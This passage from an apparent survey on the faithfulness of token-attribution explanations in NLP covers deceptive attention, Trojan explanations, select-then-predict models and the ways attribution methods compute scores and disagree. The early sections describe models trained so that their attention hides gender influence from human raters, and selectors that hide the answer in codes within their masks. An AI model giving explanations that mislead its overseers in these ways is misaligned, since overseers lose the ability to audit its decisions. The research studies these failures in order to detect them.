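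Pruthi and colleagues then showed heatmaps from the surgeon task to three graduate students who didn't know about the project. The students looked at 50 biographies for each of three models, each about 96 percent accurate, and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. They thought it had for 66 percent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the penalized model. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave ordinary attention 3.00 and the penalized model's deceptive attention 2.67.

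The third model used a rival set of attention weights, trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, that often put nearly all of the attention on a single uninformative word. The students saw no influence of gender in this model either, but they gave its heatmaps a score of only 1.00. They could apparently tell that something was wrong with these heatmaps, whereas the deceptive model's heatmaps still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

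Three raters is very few, and the zero can't properly be compared with the 66 percent, because nobody established which individual predictions depended on gender. Still, the raters were wrong about the penalized model despite agreeing almost perfectly. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two people, was 0.97, higher than for any dataset in ERASER.

### Plausible methods compared with faithful ones

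Pruthi and colleagues set out to deceive. A defender of plausibility could reply that ordinary methods are not designed to deceive, and that in practice the more convincing heatmap may usually be the more accurate one. DeYoung and colleagues' results bear on this empirical question. On each of the seven datasets, they scored tokens for a single model using attention, gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. They measured plausibility by AUPRC. One of their measures of faithfulness was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring tokens are removed.

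Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven. For the film reviews, the two measures gave opposite rankings: AUPRC was 0.42 for attention, 0.39 for gradients and 0.28 for LIME, while comprehensiveness was 0.13, 0.14 and 0.19. LIME came first on both measures for FEVER and e-SNLI, so the two properties don't always conflict. Agreement with people can also be nearly meaningless when texts are short. On CoS-E, where the average text has 28 tokens, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.59, higher than either gradients or LIME. Removing tokens is an imperfect test too, so these figures show that the two measures can give different rankings, but they don't prove that attention is the least faithful of the three.

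In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) report that a wider comparison by Atanasova and colleagues reached a similar result, finding no correlation between how faithful explanations were and how plausible they were. Chrysostomou and Aletras gave this as their reason for not testing their own explanations on people.

The pattern persists in current language models. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, used a technique from fluid mechanics to find the dominant patterns in how a model's hidden state changes from token to token. Their method scores each token by how far it moves the state along those patterns. They tested it on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which they had trained to classify product reviews, hateful posts and fake news. For reference rationales, they had another language model, GPT-4.1, rank the important words in each text.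 On a sample of 100 texts per dataset, its rankings agreed with those of two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The comparison therefore measures plausibility indirectly, using GPT-4.1's rankings in place of human ones.

DMDINTEL usually had the highest recall of the reference words. Joshi and colleagues then masked the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. For hateful posts and the Llama model, DMDINTEL found 64 percent of the reference words, while integrated gradients and principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data) each found 60 percent. Masking DMDINTEL's words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 45.5 points, compared with 50.7 and 56.9 for the other two, so its words mattered least to the model even though they best matched the reference rationales.

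In Joshi and colleagues' masking test, DMDINTEL came last of the three methods on accuracy in four of nine comparisons, although they write that it consistently comes first or second. The method with the best recall caused the largest loss of accuracy in only three of the nine, so recall would have been a poor guide to which words these classifiers needed.

Another option is to change the model so that it relies on words that make sense to people. Strout and colleagues did something like this by training sentence weights on human rationales. Chrysostomou and Aletras used a keyword-finding algorithm instead of people, and penalized transformer models when their attention diverged from the keywords. They then removed tokens in order of score until the decision changed, expecting a more faithful method to need fewer removals. The new models needed significantly fewer in 19 of 20 comparisons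 across five datasets and four scoring methods. On MultiRC, with attention as the score, the share of tokens removed fell from 40 percent to 19 percent, and the model classified as well as before. Chrysostomou and Aletras did not test whether people also found these more faithful explanations more convincing.

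## The case for degrees of faithfulness and for matching what readers infer

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as evidence of what a model did, which puts them close to the defenders of strict responsibility. But in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they argue that no method will ever be completely faithful, so researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that even a true list of the words a model used can mislead, because readers also draw conclusions about how the model used them.

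### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers have no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they test explanations for properties they think a faithful one should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions that these tests rely on.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. An explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a list of rules, is also unfaithful if its decisions differ from the model's. But if "waste" and "time" always occur together in a set of reviews, a classifier that relies on "waste" can agree on every review with one that relies on "time", although their correct heatmaps differ. The assumption can fail even when two models agree on every possible text, as Lyu and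 colleagues argue with their example of sorting algorithms. Their objection matters less for token responsibility than for accounts of a model's inner steps, because if two models agree on every possible input, including inputs with tokens missing, deleting a token has the same effect in both.

The prediction assumption holds that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that produce similar outputs. Lyu and colleagues imagine two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of the fur. In theory, a classifier could recognize one by the body and the other by the ears. They report that Ju and colleagues found real cases in which models gave the same label to reviews with similar meanings but reasoned differently. It is also unclear what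 counts as a small change to a text. You can brighten a pixel slightly, but replacing "waste" with "loss" may be a large change for the model.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If so, heatmaps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Tests that delete the highest-scoring words rely on this assumption, but it fails for phrases such as "not bad". The word "bad" pushes a sentiment classifier towards negative by itself but towards positive after "not", so its contribution depends on the word before it. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption.

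### Why an explanation might have to be wrong somewhere

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to show that methods are *not* faithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive because they expect every method to fail, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. There are more ways for a model to reason than there are explanations, so by the pigeonhole principle some of those ways must share an explanation. For some inputs, the explanation must therefore deviate from the reasoning.

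This argument, like Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong, is stronger against explanations that stand in for the model than against heatmaps, which can be incomplete without being false. Jacovi and Goldberg give a better, empirical reason to expect errors. They point to the many studies in which neural networks behave strangely on slightly altered inputs, and an explanation method would have to be right about all of those inputs too.

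Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or trustworthy only within one neighbourhood of similar inputs. Suppose that deleting the top-ranked word changes a classifier's decision in nine out of ten short reviews but in only half of the long ones. The method fails a yes-or-no standard, but a developer applying a graded one could still use it on short reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg do not supply a formula for the grade, leaving that to other researchers as a "central challenge".

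### Models that select first and predict second

Another way to get faithful explanations is to build a model that has to use them. Lei and colleagues did this with their two-network model. Jacovi and Goldberg call the network that picks the words the selector, $m_s$, and the one that sees only those words the predictor, $m_p$, and write the whole model as

$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x)$$

The selector's output is a mask $h$, with a 1 for each token it keeps and a 0 for each token it hides. For "what a waste of time", the mask 0 0 1 0 1 passes on only "waste" and "time". Lei and colleagues trained both networks together, without any human rationales, to minimize the expected value of

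$$\lVert m_p(h \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t h_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |h_t - h_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating against the true rating $y$. The other terms penalize selecting many words and selecting words that are scattered. On beer reviews, 96 percent of the words it selected for appearance came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance, compared with 81 percent for an attention model.

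Researchers accept these rationales as faithful because the selected words are provably the predictor's only input. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also says the design ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". However, the training formula only rewards accurate ratings from a few neighbouring words and doesn't require the predictor to use what those words mean.

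### Trojan explanations

The selector takes the whole text as input, so it can predict the answer and encode it in the mask. It might keep the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The predictor could then give the right answer from the word's position alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The selector could also encode the answer in the tokens themselves, for example by keeping commas for one class and full stops for another.

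To see whether masks carry such information, they trained a separate recurrent network to predict the model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. They did this for the jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues and for FRESH, a later design by Jain and colleagues that trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the percentage of decisions the network predicted correctly.

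| Dataset | Chance | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor uses the pattern, only that nothing guarantees it doesn't. A mask can be informative for innocent reasons, since critics may tend to put their harshest remarks at the end and the mask also reveals how long the text is. In a second test, which has a better baseline, they predicted decisions from the length of the highlighted text and its counts of capitals and certain punctuation marks, then did the same with the full text. For the jointly trained model on IMDB, the highlighted text gave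 57.8 percent and the full text 51.2. The difference is small, but the selection had made punctuation and length more informative than they were in the original reviews.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a much clearer case in images. They trained L2X, a joint model, to recognize handwritten digits from a single pixel chosen by its selector, and it was right 96 percent of the time. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector must have encoded the answer in the pixel's position. They also proved that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on selections never selects more than one feature.

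They also proved that joint training can produce rationales that leave out features that matter for every prediction. For example, troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which of the two images to pass on. The choice itself indicates to the predictor which case applies, so troponin never appears in the rationale. *Hide&Seek* (2026) extends the problem to outputs that depend only on which range a feature falls in, such as whether it is negative.

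Jethani and colleagues propose detecting such codes by training a fresh predictor on random selections of tokens, whose positions carry no information about the answer. If that predictor can't recover the answer from a rationale, the original model was probably relying on a code.

Similar codes appear in text. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), a selector chose the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. Liu and colleagues show a beer review, correctly classified as positive about appearance, whose entire rationale is a full stop. They also trained a selector to pick a random tenth of each review, and the predictor still reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 percent on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The 95 percent accuracy did not generalize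 well to new reviews, which suggests that much of it was overfitting. Even so, a predictor that learns from worthless selections can lead the selector to keep making them.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues train a third network to find selections that push the predictor towards the wrong class, and train the predictor to treat those selections as uninformative. On the beer reviews, this training reduced the attacks' success rate from very high to about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

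### A selector that has already decided

A selector can also hide the basis for its decision without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg invented this review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews and to imitate the rationales people give, which would not mention a country. It classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes on "disappointed". The predictor also predicts negative, based on the ordinary meaning of that word. If the review had said "Hawaii" instead, the prediction would have been positive. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

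They take such cases as proof that faithfulness is not enough. A defender of strict responsibility can reply that the rationale was never faithful, because the model $f$ in the definition is the whole system, including the selector. Replacing "Iran" changes the system's output, so "Iran" was responsible, and a rationale without it omits the main cause. On this view, the certificate of exclusion applies only to the predictor, and researchers have wrongly extended it to the whole model. This reply seems right for the dominant selector and for codes in the mask. It is less satisfying for the full stop in the beer review. The predictor responded to the full stop, so highlighting it is accurate about the predictor, but a reader would learn almost nothing about why the beer got a positive verdict.

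Jacovi and Goldberg explain the gap with an idea from social psychology. People explain behaviour by giving a chain of causes, but they also attribute intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They do this even with objects. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Readers of a highlighted text will likewise attribute an intention to the model. They may assume that it first selected the highlight as a summary and then based its decision on that summary. Or they may assume that it made its decision from the full text and then selected the highlight as supporting evidence.

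An explanation has aligned faithfulness if it accurately describes what caused the decision and the model behaves the way the explanation leads readers to expect. Readers are likely to take a highlight either as a neutral summary of the input or as evidence for a decision already made. Select-then-predict models can guarantee neither. The selector's choice of words may already determine the decision, in which case the highlight isn't a neutral summary. The model also makes its prediction only after selecting the highlight, so the highlight isn't offered as evidence for an earlier decision.

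Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish alignment from plausibility. A plausible explanation convinces the reader that the decision was right, while an aligned one helps the reader correctly understand what the model did, and the reader may then conclude that the decision was absurd. They consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

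### Predicting first, then verifying

Their remedy, predict-select-verify, reverses the order:

1. The predictor reads the full text and makes a prediction, $\hat{y} = m_p(x)$.
2. The selector picks a highlight $h$ to support that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the highlighted words alone, and the highlight counts only if $m_p(h \odot x) = \hat{y}$.

The selector can no longer influence the decision or pass coded information to the predictor, because the decision is made first. Accuracy is also unaffected, whereas select-then-predict models often make more errors than models that read the full text. The predictor still has to process texts with many words missing, so Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, which was originally trained to fill in masked words, and trained it further on randomly highlighted texts.

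Many different highlights can pass the check, and some are trivial. To find informative ones, the researchers compare the model's chosen class with an alternative. For example, a news story about faulty Siemens phones belonged under business, but the model filed it under science and technology. Without the headline, the model chose business. Putting back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" switched its choice back to science and technology, which shows a developer where to look for the error.

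The check proves something weaker than responsibility, though. Suppose a classifier calls the film review negative because of "Iran" but would also call "disappointed" negative by itself. The highlight "disappointed" then passes without revealing the influence of "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight supports the decision but need not include everything that influenced it. It is aligned only if readers take it in that limited sense. Their list of possible readings comes from argument rather than from asking readers, so whether readers take it that way would have to be tested on people.

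### Graded against what?

A defender of the strict definition can accept that faithfulness comes in degrees and still ask what the degrees measure. Calling a heatmap 80 percent faithful requires a definition of 100 percent, and the obvious one is that every score matches its token's actual responsibility. Reporting degrees of faithfulness would then change how researchers describe a method's errors without changing what counts as an error.

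Later attempts at a grade run into this problem. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, treat a model as a series of steps and suggest the score

$$\Phi = \sum_i \epsilon_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is how accurately the explanation describes step $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is how much of that step the evidence covers. For attention weights, they suggest measuring coverage by the attention layer's share of the model's parameters. But a layer with few parameters can have a large effect on the output. They also don't say how to measure $\phi_i$, which is the hard part. They do make the useful point that attention weights are only numbers, so only people's interpretation of them can be aligned or misaligned.

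In 2024, Lyu and colleagues still found no consensus on how to measure faithfulness. Most papers used a single test, and results from different papers often conflicted. Lyu and colleagues asked researchers to define faithfulness before testing for it and to state their assumptions. Madsen and colleagues' conditions, which tie faithfulness to specified interventions and a stated error, come closer to the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

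Numerical measures are now plentiful, but they disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight of them in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They proved that three well-known measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A made-up example shows how this happens. A classifier gives "what a waste of time" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and gives altered versions these probabilities:

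| Word | Only this word kept | Only this word removed |
|---|---|---|
| waste | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| time | 0.60 | 0.75 |

"Waste" is the better rationale if the aim is to preserve the prediction with the rationale alone, because keeping only "waste" lowers the probability by 0.20, while keeping only "time" lowers it by 0.30. But "time" is better if a rationale should be necessary to the prediction, since removing it lowers the probability by 0.15, compared with 0.10 for "waste".

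Shanklin and colleagues don't think either measure is mistaken. Faithfulness "can only be assessed against a definite claim", and highlighting a word doesn't specify one. It may mean that the word was enough for the prediction or that the prediction depended on it. This partly answers the strict defender, since an explanation can be graded against the claim once the claim is fixed. It also creates a problem for the responsibility definition, because "actually led to the prediction" could mean either.

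They argue that what is claimed for an explanation should depend on how it is used, and they test this on the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender can't substitute a harmless reason for the real one. But the notices are also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and the rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the principal reasons.

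## How a token's influence is computed

A researcher scores the tokens of a text by choosing a question about the model and a calculation that answers it. Six calculations are common in NLP. They answer different questions, so they can give the same token very different scores even when each is done correctly.

A toy sentiment classifier makes the differences easy to see. It looks for two words of praise, say "superb" and "moving", and its output is

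$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $x_2$ does the same for "moving". For the review "a superb and moving film", both inputs are 1 and so is the output, which means a positive verdict. With neither word the output is 0, and that empty review will serve as the baseline. One word of praise is enough for the full score, and a second adds nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network that computes this function to show where several methods go wrong.

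### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient shows how steeply the output changes with each number in a token's embedding. To get one score per token, a researcher can take the gradient's length, or L2 norm:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token at once.

The norm measures sensitivity, or how much a small change to the token would matter. Bastings and Filippova, following Ancona and colleagues, distinguish sensitivity from saliency, the marginal effect of the token that is actually there, which we can call its contribution. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the gradient at some position is (3, 0), and the word there has the embedding (0, 2). The model is quite sensitive at that position, since raising the first number would move the output a lot. But this word's first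 number is 0, so to a first approximation the word contributes nothing.

Gradient times input takes the word itself into account, through a dot product:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

For the two-number embedding this is 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. It takes the same amount of computation as before. The score estimates how much the token adds compared with a vector of zeros, assuming that the model keeps responding at its present rate all the way to zero. This assumption is true in a linear model, so the scores there are exact, but it can be badly wrong in a deep network.

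It is wrong for the toy classifier, where both methods give both words 0. The two inputs add up to 2, well past the cap at 1, so a small change to either doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. This problem is called saturation, and it can occur without a hard cap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0.034, about 3 percent of its effect.

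Sometimes only the last step of a model saturates. If the toy classifier's cap came from converting the logit to a probability, a researcher could explain the logit instead. The logit would be $x_1 + x_2$, so each word would have a gradient of 1.

### Removing one token

An obvious remedy is to take a bigger step. Occlusion removes one token completely and measures how far the output falls:

$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus i})$$

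A token's score is how much lower the model's output would be without that token, with everything else unchanged. To get the input without the token, $x_{\setminus i}$, some researchers replace its embedding with zeros, while others delete it from the text. Scoring every token takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each token, so a film review of 179 tokens takes 180 passes.

For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, occlusion correctly gives 0.993. It fails for the toy classifier because, after "superb" is removed, "moving" still brings the output to 1. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, and removing "moving" instead also gives 0.

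So three methods produce a blank heatmap for a review that the classifier labels positive only because of its praise. Each 0 is correct for what that method measures, since neither word was needed while the other was there. But removing both words takes the output from 1 to 0. A developer who read the blank heatmap as a measure of responsibility would conclude that praise doesn't affect the classifier's output, and might look for a shortcut that doesn't exist. This case is probably not rare, because critics tend to state their verdict more than once.

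### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the flat region by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The toy example works out as follows:

1. Start at the baseline, where both inputs are 0, and raise them together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, each input is $\alpha$ and their sum is $2\alpha$.
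2. Until $\alpha$ reaches 1/2, the sum is below the cap and each input has a gradient of 1.
3. After that, the sum is above the cap and both gradients are 0.
4. The average gradient is therefore 1/2. Each input rose by 1, so each word scores 1/2.

The two scores add up to 1, the amount by which the output rose from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for practically any neural network, so the scores can't all be 0 when the prediction differs from the baseline's. But each word's score of one half doesn't measure what that word could do alone, since either word alone would have produced the whole output.

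A program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points on the line, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. With one point and a baseline of zeros, the method is gradient times input, and the toy scores are 0. With 5 points they are 0.4 each, and with 25 points they are 0.48. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the difference in output and using more points if they don't. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum to within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which was more nonlinear.

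### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the output itself. It starts with the model's output as the total relevance and works back towards the input. At each layer, every unit hands its relevance to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied. If unit $i$ supplied $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, the standard rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

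where $z_j$ is everything unit $j$ received and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For example, a unit with a relevance of 2 that received 3 from one input and 1 from another passes back 1.5 and 0.5. A token's score is the total that arrives at its embedding. The whole procedure takes one forward pass and one specially modified backward pass.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but some of it may never reach a token. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that a share goes to the network's biases, which are constants added regardless of the input. In the toy example, all of it does. The network of Shrikumar and colleagues has a hidden unit $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and outputs $1 - h$. For the review, $h$ is 0 and contributes nothing, so all of the relevance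 goes to the constant 1. Both words score 0 again because, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the original LRP rules amount to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. Their own method, DeepLIFT, instead passes back differences from a baseline. Without any praise, $h$ would have been 1, so its fall to 0 accounts for the rise in the output, and each word gets 1/2.

The rule above doesn't cover the attention layers in transformers, which multiply attention weights by value vectors (the representations that the weights combine), because both factors depend on the text. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of extending the rule. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor, then traces the weights' half back through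 the softmax to the representations that produced the weights.

AttnLRP splits a product's score equally between its two factors, so the scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies, as You and colleagues show with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ for inputs of 2, 3 and 4. The product is 24 in any order. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)$ first, the rule gives $x_3$ half of the 24 and splits the rest, for scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $(x_2 x_3)$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros gives each input 8 in both cases. AttnLRP therefore violates implementation invariance, the principle that two networks that always give the same output should get the same scores. This is a defect when the scores are used to claim how the output depends on the tokens, because the order of multiplication doesn't change that dependence.

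You and colleagues also compared both variants with leave-one-out (occlusion) scores on BERT and two sets of film reviews. CP-LRP matched these scores better, and treating attention as constant helped most in the middle and later layers. However, AttnLRP does better in tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores. The study used leave-one-out as its reference because it depends only on the model's output. But leave-one-out gives 0 to both words of praise in the toy review, so a method can match it closely and still miss words that mattered.

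The newer variants are easy to run. Arras and colleagues show how to compute AttnLRP as gradient times input with altered gradients, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a similar shortcut that needs one backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP rules to the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so the method isn't tied to one architecture.

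### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. A program makes many copies of the text with some tokens missing, runs the model on each, and fits a linear function to the results. If $z_i$ is 1 when token $i$ is kept and 0 when it is missing, the function is $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, and the fit minimizes

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f_c(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

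Here $x_z$ is the altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the function simple. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the token's score, which estimates how much the token's presence raises the output on average across nearby copies. LIME takes one forward pass per copy. It usually samples the copies at random, so a second run may give slightly different scores.

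The toy review has only four versions, and the output is 1 for the three that contain some praise and 0 for the empty one. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, each word scores 1/2. If the original instead has a weight of 1, the versions with one word missing have 0.5, and the empty version has 0.1, the scores fall to 0.2. If the empty version has no weight, they fall to 0, because the output is 1 in every version that still counts. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in general terms: the neighbourhood used by LIME may lie entirely within the flat part of the function. With one particular weighting, the scores become Shapley values, which divide credit by a rule from game theory.

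| Measure | Question it answers | Passes through the model | Score of each word of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | How much would a tiny change to this token's embedding matter? | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Gradient times input | How much would this token add if the model were linear? | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 |
| Occlusion | How far would the output fall without this token alone? | 1 forward, plus 1 per token | 0 |
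| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from the baseline does this token account for on a straight path? | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | 1/2 |
| LRP | How much of the output goes back to this token under the chosen rules? | 1 forward, 1 modified backward | 0 |
| LIME | How much does this token raise the output on average in nearby texts? | 1 forward per altered copy | 0 to 1/2, depending on the weights |

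### From hundreds of numbers to one

Each toy input is a single number, but a real embedding has hundreds, and the gradient has one entry for each. Researchers reduce these entries to one score in several ways. Arras and colleagues use either the L1 norm, which adds up the entries' absolute values, or the square of the L2 norm, which adds up their squares. With either method, a reader can sum the scores of word pieces to get a score for the whole word.

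The L1 norm and the squared L2 norm can rank tokens differently. If two tokens have gradients (3, 0) and (2, 2), their L1 norms are 3 and 4, but their squared L2 norms are 9 and 8. Arras and colleagues tried both norms and reported the better result. They could tell which was better because their test had known answers, which someone explaining a new prediction doesn't have.

Norms also lose the sign, so a large norm for "waste" could mean that the word pushed the classifier either towards "negative" or away from it. Dot products keep the sign. Integrated gradients also keeps it if the researcher sums the entries for each token, and this sum preserves completeness. A heatmap of absolute values doesn't show the sign, even if the scores have one.

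### Compared with what?

The baseline matters more than any of this. The toy scores of 1/2 came from a baseline of 0 for both words. In a real model, a researcher might use a mask token in every position as the baseline, and the mask's embedding might affect the output as a weak word of praise would. If each mask counts as 1/4 of a word of praise, the output starts at 0.5 and integrated gradients gives each word only 1/4. If each mask counts as 1/2, the output starts at 1 and both scores are 0.

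The choice of baseline can also shift all of one token's credit to another. Sarpong and Commey take $f = x_1 x_2$, in which both inputs have to be present, and set both to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2 of the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second has changed. They consider both answers valid, since each explains the change from its own baseline.

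Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. For images they use a black image. For text they use all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any word, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) instead fills the baseline with mask or padding tokens but leaves the start and end tokens unchanged, so these always score 0. It also describes a variant that replaces the straight line with another path, because points on the line, such as 30% of the embedding of "superb", don't resemble text and don't occur in training.

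Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they sometimes used several shuffled versions of the input as baselines and averaged the scores. But the question may have no single good answer, and Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because, without known answers, there is no criterion for choosing its settings. Sarpong and Commey report that, in work by Sturmfels and colleagues, changing the baseline from zero to the average input could reverse the sign of most scores. Sarpong and Commey consider this a fault only if an author fails to name the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct ones. That seems right, since the claim that "superb" is responsible for half of the rise from an empty review would have no definite meaning if it didn't mention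 the empty review.

Methods without an explicit baseline still use an implicit one. Gradient times input compares each token with a vector of zeros, while occlusion and LIME require a substitute for a missing word.

### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 nearly always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared most about which features ranked highest and in what order. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured feature agreement, the share of the top features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement, the share that both methods also rank in the same position.

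In one study, six methods were used to explain the predictions of an LSTM trained to sort sentences from news articles by topic: gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values). The study compared the methods' top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Gradients and gradient times input agreed more than most pairs, but their feature agreement was only 0.61.

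Rank agreement exaggerates the conflict between methods. If one method puts an extra word at the top of an otherwise identical list, every other word moves down a place, and rank agreement falls to 0 even though ten of the eleven words are the same. Rank correlation is fairer because it compares the order of all the words, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others, which is still low for methods that people use interchangeably.

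The choice of unit to rank also had a large effect. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions of photographs in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90), but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

Krishna and colleagues then asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on and how they usually decide. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

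Later studies looked for causes and found similar conflicts elsewhere. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to examine misreadings caused by the baseline and by how heatmaps are drawn. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), LIME and integrated gradients were used to rank the same sets of candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions, and they ranked the same one first only about a fifth of the time. This figure can't be compared with those for words because it comes from ranking whole explanations. In the same study, training language models to give explanations that fit one method's scores didn't improve the fit with the other's.

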